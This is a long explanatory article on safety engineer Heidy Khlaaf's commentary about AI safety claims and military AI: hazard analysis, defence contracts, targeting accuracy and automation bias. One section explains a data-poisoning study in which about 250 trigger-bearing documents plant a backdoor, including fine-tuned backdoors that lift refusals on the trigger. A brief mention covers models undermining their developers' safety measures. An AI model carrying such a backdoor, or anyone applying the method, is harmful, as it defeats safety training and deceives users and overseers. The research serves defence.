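# Heidy Khlaaf's interviews, press commentary and talks on AI safety and military AI

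## Safety engineering and Khlaaf's years at OpenAI and Trail of Bits

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute in New York that often criticizes the AI industry. Since 2024, journalists have quoted her mostly on military AI and on AI companies' safety claims. Her comments draw on the older field of safety engineering, in which engineers have to show that a reactor control or a flight computer is safe enough for its job before it is used.

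Khlaaf took her doctorate at University College London in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. By March 2019, the date of her *Leader spotlight* interview with GitHub, she was a consultant at the safety firm Adelard, working on nuclear plants, avionics, medical devices and autonomous systems. Her AI Now Institute biography also lists safety audits of drones. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the introduction to a later interview, the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. By March 2023 she was at the security company Trail of Bits, where she directed engineering for the AI assurance team, and from there she went to AI Now. Her employer's biography of her calls the framework she developed at OpenAI "a de facto methodology used across AI labs" but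 names no lab that uses it.

### How safety engineers work

Safety engineering is the discipline of showing that a system whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers therefore start by establishing what the system is for, who operates it and where. They then carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could cause harm. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can result in the system producing harm, and the risk depends on the severity of the harm and the probability of the hazard. Engineers compare each risk with a risk threshold, the level above which nobody may use the system. If a risk is too high, they add controls and rate it again.

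Suppose a programmer uses a code-writing AI model to help write software for an infusion pump, the bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The model suggests a routine that accepts new dose settings over the hospital network without checking who sent them. The pump passes every ordinary test, but an intruder or a faulty machine elsewhere on the network can change the dose, which could kill the patient.

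An engineer can rate a hazard like this one using the scale in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). Khlaaf and her colleagues took the scale's structure from the US Defense Department's system safety standard and rewrote the severity categories for language models.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
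|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with management review |
| Probable (B) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with management review |
| Occasional (C) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| Remote (D) | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with management review | Acceptable |
| Improbable (E) | Acceptable with management review | Acceptable with management review | Acceptable with management review | Acceptable |

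"Unacceptable" means that the operator must stop and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" leaves the decision to senior management.

The pump falls in category 1 because someone could die. If the engineers judge the likelihood to be occasional, the rating is 1C and work stops. They might then run a security scanner over all generated code and have a second engineer review every network routine, which could reduce the likelihood to remote (1D). A mechanical limit on the flow rate would reduce the severity instead, because the intruder could still change the dose, but perhaps not to a lethal one.

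The manufacturer then collects evidence (test results, reviews and design records) into a safety case, a documented argument that the pump is safe for its intended use. An assessor who did not build the pump examines the safety case. Khlaaf pointed out in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* that US regulators require safety cases from infusion pump manufacturers. The people involved have to decide whether this pump, with this code in it, is safe enough at a bedside, not whether the code-writing model is safe in general.

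In 2019 Khlaaf tried to interest ordinary software engineers in these methods with a talk at SREcon19, a USENIX conference in Dublin. Adelard describes the talk, "Applicable and Achievable Formal Verification", as a keynote that introduced the verification tools of safety-critical industry and addressed misconceptions about what they can do. In *Following the Path of Safety-Critical Systems*, a book chapter, Khlaaf similarly called it a myth that such techniques are needlessly rigorous and belong only in the most critical systems. She was less confident about machine learning. Discussing a project on the assurance of self-driving vehicles, which covered technical methods and advice to regulators, she told GitHub, "There are more unknowns than there are knowns".

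### The Codex hazard analysis

At OpenAI she applied the methods to Codex, a GPT large language model trained on very large amounts of text and then on public code from GitHub. Programmers could use it through the Copilot assistant. OpenAI published the first findings in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper by Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and several dozen colleagues, including Khlaaf. The full framework followed in July 2022, a year after she had left.

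A conventional hazard analysis assumes that engineers know what their system can do and how it tends to fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues evaluated its capabilities before analysing its hazards, an order they admitted might look backwards. They graded programming requests by how abstract they were and how much reasoning about a program's state they required. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It produced no correct solutions to problems in which several processes had to run at once and stay synchronised. Whether its code was correct often depended on a single word in the request. It could not handle specifications for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

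They then looked for hazards under six headings: applications, alignment, system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Besides physical injury, they counted harms such as manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement that caused someone to lose a job or a service.

In one of three sample entries, a programmer's code already contains a bug and Codex suggests more defective code, leaving users' security exposed. The team rated this risk 2B, which on their scale means stop and rectify immediately. With security scanning, targeted training and better documentation, the rating fell to 2C, still a matter for senior management. Code biased against some groups of people got the same two ratings.

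The remaining entry covered state actors or others using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. It was rated 1E, catastrophic but improbable, and the only reason given for "improbable" was that Codex was not good enough. After controls such as rate limits, the rating became 3E, which lowered the severity. That change is hard to follow, since limiting how much code a user can request should make a weapons project less likely, not less deadly, but it matters little because both ratings fall in the same band. The reliance on Codex's limitations matters more. Current models passed those limitations long ago, so a 2021 rating based on them is out of date. Khlaaf and her colleagues had said that this risk might grow as the model advanced, and they planned to keep evaluating its capabilities for as long as the product was in use.

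The numbers call for some caution because they come from expert judgement on a five-step likelihood scale, the table was a simplified sample, and the team called it an open question how far any control really lowers a risk. The framework does not need precise numbers to make a company write down what could go wrong and who has to sign it off. It would have been weak proof that Codex was safe, and Khlaaf and colleagues did not present it as proof.

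The team also worried that programmers might come to trust the model so much that they missed mistakes they would otherwise have caught, which the team casually called "falling asleep at the wheel". The usual term is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. The modest remedies were to highlight the generated code and add a delay between suggestions so that people read them.

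### Safety, alignment and the missing intended use

Trail of Bits launched its AI assurance practice in March 2023 with Khlaaf's paper and a company blog post, *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), which contrasted the new work with "marketing hype and exaggerated commercial messaging". The paper criticizes the AI field's vocabulary and revises the Codex framework. Khlaaf now wrote that the framework's hazard sources were too general to help anyone find hazards systematically, and that it was unclear how to apply the method across the many uses of a general model such as GPT-3.

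Khlaaf objected most to the term "alignment", the effort to steer AI systems toward human goals and values. In engineering terms, she argued, an alignment goal is a system requirement, a statement of what the system must do to satisfy the people who want it. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment around it, and a system can meet every requirement and still do harm. If a nurse misplaces a decimal point and an infusion pump delivers exactly the dose she typed, the pump has followed its instructions and the patient may die. Engineers add a dose limit because they have analysed the hazards. In Khlaaf's view, the confusion had let AI developers "abdicate safety by equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent". She later made a broader version of this complaint under the name "safety revisionism".

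An alignment researcher could answer that human values include not killing patients, so a well-aligned system would query the dose. Khlaaf anticipated this objection. Even where developers include preventing harm among the values, she said, complex systems that meet well-intentioned specifications still produce harms nobody explored, and someone has to look for them. That seems right, but it shows only that alignment is not enough for safety, whereas she held that alignment should not count as part of safety at all. By contrast, the 2022 framework included alignment as one of six sources of hazards. Her 2023 account of safety also covers failures that arise while a system is working toward its intended purpose, which are a good part of what alignment researchers worry about. In practice, the two camps seem to disagree less than her wording suggests.

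She also questioned tools that AI developers had borrowed from other fields. She wrote that techniques for predicting failure from the wear and breakdown of hardware parts do not suit software, because software fails through its design and not at random. Machine learning makes this worse, since the designer decides how a model learns but not what it learns. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers were using the term for prompting a model until it produced something harmful, which she thought was closer to stress testing. She worried that words with a reputation for rigour would give the public a false sense of safety.

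Her main proposal borrowed the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so its makers have to specify the conditions it is designed for. Makers of general AI models specify nothing comparable, and Khlaaf argued that this made the models' risks impossible to assess because they had too many possible uses. She noted that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

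For AI, she proposed describing the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the points where the system takes in data or acts, the legally protected characteristics of those it affects, and the assets at stake. Assessors would work through the combinations and record the hazards each one raises. In her example, a skin cancer classifier trained on images with few or no examples of some skin tones may miss a cancer in a patient who is not white. She rated this hazard 2B. Assessors would find it because the method requires them to consider the patient's race alongside the medical use, whereas measuring average accuracy would not reveal it.

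The approach has two weaknesses. First, a risk rating requires a likelihood, and Khlaaf acknowledged that estimating likelihoods for AI systems was an unsolved problem, which she left outside the paper. Second, the assessment is organised around intended uses, so it addresses misuse less directly, although Khlaaf did include security threats in the wider safety assessment. Someone who wants a general model's help with a cyberattack will ignore its stated domain, so a company that sells open access has to consider uses it never intended.

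Khlaaf's passage on the "human in the loop" reads differently in light of her later work on weapons. The phrase means that a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect, though she also used it here for people who label data or correct a model in training. She wrote that pointing to such people had become a way to shift accountability onto them and skip further safety measures. She wanted assessors to record exactly what each person was there to do, and adopted a list of roles, including "warm body", from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price.

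### What she asked of companies and auditors

Khlaaf made her most direct requests of this period in mid-2023, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was collecting views on AI accountability. She told the agency that its definition of an audit was too narrow. She said auditors should test verifiable claims, such as a claim that a system is safe for a particular task, and use benchmark scores only as evidence for or against those claims. She also said auditors should be independent, as they are in the safety standards for industrial software.

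Khlaaf wanted legislatures and regulators to help set the thresholds for acceptable risk, rather than leaving the decision to companies. Without legal thresholds, she argued, the public was implicitly accepting those set by "those with self-interest in the development and deployment of AI-based systems". She also challenged the common complaint that regulation hinders innovation. British safety practice requires a company to reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, she wrote, no law or regulation had defined a risk threshold, and developers had given no evidence of what accountability measures would cost them, so nobody could tell whether the burden was excessive. She added that existing AI systems did not follow even rudimentary software safety and security practices.

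Khlaaf thought full safety cases were too rigorous for non-critical AI applications, and said businesses could set their own thresholds where the potential harm was low. She opposed a general licensing scheme for AI, arguing that AI systems are built in the same ways as other software and that a licence broad enough to cover them would also cover much else. In her view, AI used in medicine and aviation should be regulated under the existing rules for those fields, with new laws for new harms such as discrimination by facial recognition.

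Her criticism of the labs stayed professional. She named GPT-3, Claude, LaMDA, Bard and Stable Diffusion as models without a defined domain, and she accused developers as a group of neglecting safety. But in these documents she accused no company of deceiving the public and did not criticise OpenAI's conduct during her time there. She also had a commercial stake in the remedy, because Trail of Bits sold the kind of assessments she was recommending. The firm invited organisations to get in touch in its launch post, and the comments to the agency listed Meta and DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, among its clients.

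## The turn to military AI, 2024 to 2025

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policies and removed "military and warfare". Customers still could not use its services to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons, but the rules no longer excluded militaries as such. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later and quoted Khlaaf, who was still at Trail of Bits.

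Khlaaf said OpenAI's new policy "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". She pointed out that developing weapons and fighting wars are lawful to various extents, so a customer could obey the law and still do much of what OpenAI used to forbid. Large language models are biased, often inaccurate, and hallucinate, or invent facts. She said using them in war could only lead to "imprecise and biased operations" and more civilian casualties. She added that OpenAI knew the risks, citing the 2022 Codex framework, in which she and her OpenAI co-authors had listed weapons development as a hazard.

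OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". He said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons or injure people. In a later, more informative email, he said that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the new wording made those discussions possible. Khlaaf somewhat understated what remained of the ban, since weapons were still prohibited, but a company can sell a military many other products and services. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the wording might allow OpenAI to support military infrastructure.

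Khlaaf moved to the AI Now Institute sometime between that January and October 2024. Sarah Myers West, then its managing director, had also criticized OpenAI's new wording in The Intercept's article. Most of Khlaaf's press comments on military AI are based on papers the two later wrote.

### Commercial models in military use

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker criticized the debate about AI and national security for fixating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Officials feared that a powerful model might help someone build such a weapon, so they proposed controls on such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Others wanted to restrict the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

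The three authors thought both controls would fail. Almost no model had passed the computing threshold by then, and developers had built equally capable copies of large models with far less computing. Attackers could also extract a model's training data and some of its parameters just by querying it. Neither control covered how armies were already using AI, mostly for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets.

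Companies train commercial models partly on personal data that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. The same data is useful for watching people and putting them on target lists, and the authors said no method reliably keeps it from leaking out of a trained model. As a precedent for the harm that error-prone predictions can cause, they cited Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli military systems that had used personal data to select targets in Gaza. "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions," Khlaaf told Gizmodo in a comment that the AI Now Institute republished.

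Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that the Israeli systems were not built on general commercial models. Their evidence that armies would use such models came largely from sales pitches. Microsoft, for example, had suggested that pictures from OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield.

This is the weaker part of the paper. In its most concrete case, someone used a facial recognition service to find web pages about a stranger and had a language model pick out the person's name and job. The model sped up the search, but because it took these details from the pages, removing all personal details from its training data would not have changed the result. A government can also buy personal data directly from brokers, as the paper notes.

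Their argument about the supply chain is stronger. Military and safety-critical projects require traceability, a record of every component and where it came from. Nobody can produce that record for a commercial model, because its developer has collected text from across the web and paid large numbers of people to label data and score answers. An adversary could plant bad text or join that workforce. The paper cites Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

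Khlaaf and her co-authors concluded that armies might have to keep their AI separate from commercial models, and that developers should stop training on personal data. They were cautious about the alternative of armies training their own general models, because these would still make mistakes and attackers could still extract data from them.

### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, turned from the models to the people who decide whether those models are safe enough. They began with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr supported the atomic bombing of Japan and worked during an arms race. Even so, he thought that in a democracy engineers should only measure a risk, and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear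 power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of ordinary life.

Engineers now express many risk thresholds as safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a protective system may fail up to one in ten times when needed, compared with no more than one in 10,000 at the highest.

No government has set thresholds like these for AI. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have set their own, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculative dangers to humanity. Khlaaf and West argue that these groups have also kept the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. They call this safety revisionism, the redefinition of "safety" away from reliability and the prevention of harm to people. The argument broadens Khlaaf's 2023 objection to "alignment", which mostly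 corrected a confusion of terms, by describing who gained from that confusion. She and West left open whether anyone had weakened the standards on purpose.

Khlaaf and West's best example is the safety case. The makers of an infusion pump write one to show that they have met an existing threshold. In Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the safety case instead helps to set the threshold. Khlaaf and West objected that this removes the distinction between choosing an acceptable level of risk and proving that a system stays below it, and leaves both to the company.

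They also responded to Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They argued that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. In their view, Vance could dismiss safety so easily only because AI companies had applied the word to alignment and speculative capabilities. In a statement that the AI Now Institute released with the paper, Khlaaf said the push for military AI was "placing life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

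Two points in the paper are harder to accept. Khlaaf and West refused to use average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to approve a system just because it beats the average analyst, but a commander choosing between an analyst and a model needs some comparison between them, and Khlaaf and West rule one out. The other problem is that Starr grouped military organizations with autocracies, because both tend to put the survival of the institution ahead of risks to individuals. That fits awkwardly with the paper's presentation of military standards as part of a democratic tradition.

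### Defence contracts and the *Decoder* interview

The AI Now Institute announced in August 2025 that TIME had put Khlaaf on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. On 25 September, Hayden Field, senior AI reporter at the technology site The Verge, interviewed her on the site's podcast *Decoder*. Field wanted to know what had moved AI companies toward military work and why Khlaaf thought some of them were "far too cavalier about deploying generative AI in high-risk scenarios".

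In the introduction that the AI Now Institute published, Field wrote that OpenAI had made a deal with the weapons maker Anduril since January 2024 and had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in June 2025. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, also had a $200 million contract, and its partnership with Palantir opened its models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were selling AI to the same customers while some of their employees protested. These deals support Khlaaf's early reading of OpenAI's policy change, which was that the company was making room for military customers.

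Khlaaf objects to these contracts because she thinks armies are buying AI under weaker rules than they apply to other equipment, not because she considers military work wrong in itself. In a March 2026 PBS interview, *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, she called defence standards "some of the most strict and rigorous standards that there are". She said companies under the new contracts were "grading their own homework", because they supplied a system, said only they understood it, and then evaluated it themselves.

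Defence testers must check that a system meets its written specification, and then that it does its intended job where soldiers will use it, without unacceptable risk. AI developers mostly run general benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. Khlaaf and West argued that a model's score on puzzles doesn't show how well it would pick targets or run a command post, because the benchmark contains no requirement for either task. They criticized the Pentagon for following the developers' approach. Its Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate general AI models for defence, had tested broad capabilities and was then replaced by a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

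According to Pentagon contract wording that The Intercept reported in 2026 and the AI Now Institute excerpted, the AI companies had "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and were to predict the dangers of their own future models so that the Defense Department could "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a dubious claim with dangerous implications. The companies do have a case, since they know things about their next models that no outsider knows, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask. But under Starr's distinction, a supplier can report what it knows about a risk without also deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

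Anthropic defends its position by saying that it sets limits. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the company refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, while saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The refusal lost Anthropic government business, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing, but it did not keep AI from the Pentagon. It was also narrower than it sounded because, according to a guest on Science Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons that ran on the current Claude but not, in principle, to ones that ran on later versions.

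### The dispute over CBRN testing

Field also asked what the military push meant for people who might use AI to develop CBRN weapons. Khlaaf thinks AI companies' talk about this danger draws attention away from failures that are already happening. On PBS she said that Anthropic had more or less built its entire safety framework on CBRN, and that a company whose models help make military decisions should worry much more about whether those models pick the right targets.

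"Entire" is an overstatement, since the 2025 paper also quotes AI companies' safety frameworks on models that undermine the companies' own safety measures. But CBRN weapons do have a large place in these frameworks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. The argument for testing is that one successful attempt could kill a great many people, and that the developer is best placed to check before release. The host of a Lawfare podcast observed that the Trump administration also kept CBRN risks in its AI Action Plan, while making American dominance its main goal.

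Khlaaf's own methods partly support the companies' testing. The Codex framework's rating for weapons development depended on the model's limitations, so someone had to keep checking them. Companies do roughly that when they test each new model for CBRN knowledge. Khlaaf and West accepted that systematic safety thinking could make capability tests useful. They fairly criticized the tests for relying on hypothetical scenarios, which means a worrying result gives little idea of how likely an attack is. This weakness in the evidence is not a reason to stop testing.

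Khlaaf's best evidence that concern about CBRN crowds out other risks comes from government. The computing threshold in Biden's order followed from fear of CBRN, and it excluded nearly every model that militaries were then using. Her evidence about companies is weaker. They could test for both bioweapons risks and targeting errors, and she has not shown that worrying less about bioweapons would lead them to study targeting errors. In 2024, the military harms she emphasized were also partly a forecast, because the systems behind the deaths she cited in Gaza were not large language models.

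### How much 250 documents can do

On PBS, Khlaaf supported her supply chain argument by saying that Anthropic had "admitted" that changing about 250 documents or data points was enough to change a model's behaviour. The number comes from research that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, a few weeks after the *Decoder* interview.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

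Poisoning a model with 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

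Khlaaf cited the number correctly, and gibberish is a change in behaviour, but a television audience would probably have imagined something worse. Operators would notice if a targeting system began to print nonsense. A model that missed one side's vehicles without any obvious sign of failure would be much more dangerous, but the researchers did not test anything like that.

They came closest in experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. For this attack, however, someone would have to get into the company's own fine-tuning data rather than post pages on the web.

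Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in web text would survive the safety training that companies give models before release. When they taught another model to switch from English to German at a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It argued that getting particular documents into a company's training set is harder for attackers than producing enough of them.

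In the same answer, Khlaaf mentioned Russian and Chinese operations that publish propaganda to skew what language models produce. Those campaigns rely on repetition and need no hidden trigger, so we cannot judge their effectiveness from the 250-document result.

The study strengthens the case for traceability that she and her co-authors made in 2024. Its largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and a buyer who does not know where that text came from is unlikely to find 250 bad documents in it. Attackers could not use the open web to poison a purpose-built military model trained only on vetted data for one task. An insider still could, and might need to add only a few hundred examples.

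## The Iran war interviews: accuracy, human control and accountability, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 7,800 by late March. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on the Pentagon's best-known AI program, gave these figures to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

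On 6 March 2026 Khlaaf appeared on Al Jazeera's *How is the US using Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran?* and on CBC's podcast *Front Burner*. She made her case at length on PBS on 18 March and in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* on 13 August. She argued that AI systems are too inaccurate for targeting and that having a person approve each target does not solve the problem. She also said that AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible when a strike kills civilians.

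Most of this commentary concerns Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for people and vehicles, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google worked on it first but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, a decision support system that combines data and recommends actions, including targets, for a person to approve. The system now combines about 179 data feeds on one digital map, and officers can use Claude through it.

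### What the accuracy figures measured

On PBS, Khlaaf said that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations and as low as 50% on average, "not far from flipping a coin". The figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that helped develop the system. According to a news item on Nordot, the task was to identify a tank, and Maven's accuracy in snow was 30%.

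Khlaaf was right about the 30%, but the average was about 60%, not 50%. In August she gave the range as "30 to 60%", which matches these figures. The snow figure is probably a poor guide to Iran, since Maven's training data emphasised deserts and its success rate drops elsewhere. She also left out the human analysts' score in both interviews. They got about one object in six wrong, so some of Maven's errors must come from the difficulty of the pictures.

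The coin comparison is misleading because a program that guessed at random where the tanks were in a satellite image would find almost none of them. More importantly, the 60% figure does not measure how often Maven mistakes something harmless for a target. Suppose an area contains 50 tanks and 1,000 civilian trucks, and a program finds 30 of the tanks. If it mistakes 1% of the trucks for tanks, 10 of its 40 alerts are false. If it mistakes 10% of them, 100 of its 130 alerts are false. The program finds 60% of the tanks in both cases, but it would be far more dangerous to civilians in the second.

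Khlaaf also cited an Air Force targeting model "which they thought had 90% accuracy" and which reached only 25% in practice. Her example comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 report on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. An experimental program had done well at spotting a single surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It was right about 25% of the time when it had to spot several missiles using data from another sensor, almost directly overhead. The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, not an accuracy the Air Force had measured, and the program was being tested rather than used in an operation.

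The true version arguably helps Khlaaf's case more. An officer can allow for a system's known weakness, but gets no warning when a system is wrong and reports 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should stop developing such tools.

A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken attack. In 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, as Shabibi reported in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection would have counted as correct in a test of object recognition,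 because there was a vehicle. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf discussed this gap between a model's accuracy score and its performance in the field on the podcast *Responsible Bytes*, but on television she quoted the scores without mentioning the gap.

None of these numbers measures the accuracy of large language models. Khlaaf told PBS that research had shown commercial general models to be much less accurate than purpose-built military ones, but she gave no figure. Manson told Bateman that language models were not finding targets in images in Iran, and that they sped up the steps leading to a decision. An error rate for language models' work on those steps would be more useful for judging Claude than Maven's score on tanks.

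The figures are also old. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officers found that their algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. They gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the models overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles, according to Manson. That doesn't show that Maven is accurate enough now, but accuracy scores can be out of date within a year.

Khlaaf's best example of a language model's error comes from Gaza. She told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In her telling, a model mistranslated a word like "payment" as "payload" and people ended up on a target list, though somebody caught the mistake. This is better evidence than she and her co-authors had in 2024, when they relied largely on companies' sales pitches to argue that armies would use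 general models. But we can't judge from one case how often such errors happen or how many get through.

### How much checking a person can do

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one, while a decision support system requires a person's approval. Khlaaf called this distinction "pretty superficial in practice" because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. She said officers do this even when the law requires them to check, and that they often have only seconds to do so. She added that Palantir's software makes it hard to see which parts of a recommendation came from AI.

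The distinction has legal consequences. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the definition used in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so a treaty based on it would not cover Maven. If Khlaaf is right, such a treaty would miss much of the danger.

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated story that follows a fictional strike through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. A phone enters a monitored site and sends a text message. The duty translator is unavailable, so an analyst relies on a machine translation containing the words "launching soon". The software links the phone to a man called Christo and uses his contacts, posts and movements to rate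 his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army. He scores seven out of ten, which is enough to classify him as a fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating.

The story explains well how mistakes can build up, but it is invented, so it doesn't show how often real analysts behave this way. If five steps are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain is right 59% of the time. A real chain could be more accurate, because a later step may expose an earlier mistake, or less accurate, because an analyst who has read "launching soon" will probably see crates as weapons.

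Khlaaf told PBS that the military hopes Maven will let it select 1,000 targets an hour, and that 20 people could replace 2,000. Both numbers come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews with the system's developers. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Separately, army leaders hoped that units would one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Khlaaf left out the dismissals, and nobody had shown that 20 people could work at that speed.

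For example, 20 people working for an hour have 72,000 seconds between them, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. The table compares this with two daily rates that Manson gave for Maven, as reported by GZERO Media (2026). It assumes that 20 people are always on duty and do nothing else, and that one person handles each target.

| Rate | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, the army's hope | 72 seconds |
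| 5,000 a day, Maven with language models | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 1,000 a day, Maven before language models | 28 minutes 48 seconds |

Seventy-two seconds might be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but not to find a translator or check whether a building has changed use. The real number of reviewers in Iran may have been much higher than 20, and some targets may have been chosen long before. Still, Manson thinks there is less chance to verify or cross-check as the process speeds up. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September.

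People do sometimes fail in the way Khlaaf describes. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew followed the recommendation and fired, killing both men on board the jet. Automation bias was only one cause. A Royal Air Force inquiry also blamed the firing rules, the battery's autonomous operation and several technical and procedural failures, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

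People also catch errors. Soldiers working with Maven noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, and had the developers improve it. Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle-network programs, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess AI when its task is narrow, because they have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like. Some soldiers trust AI too little. In one DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

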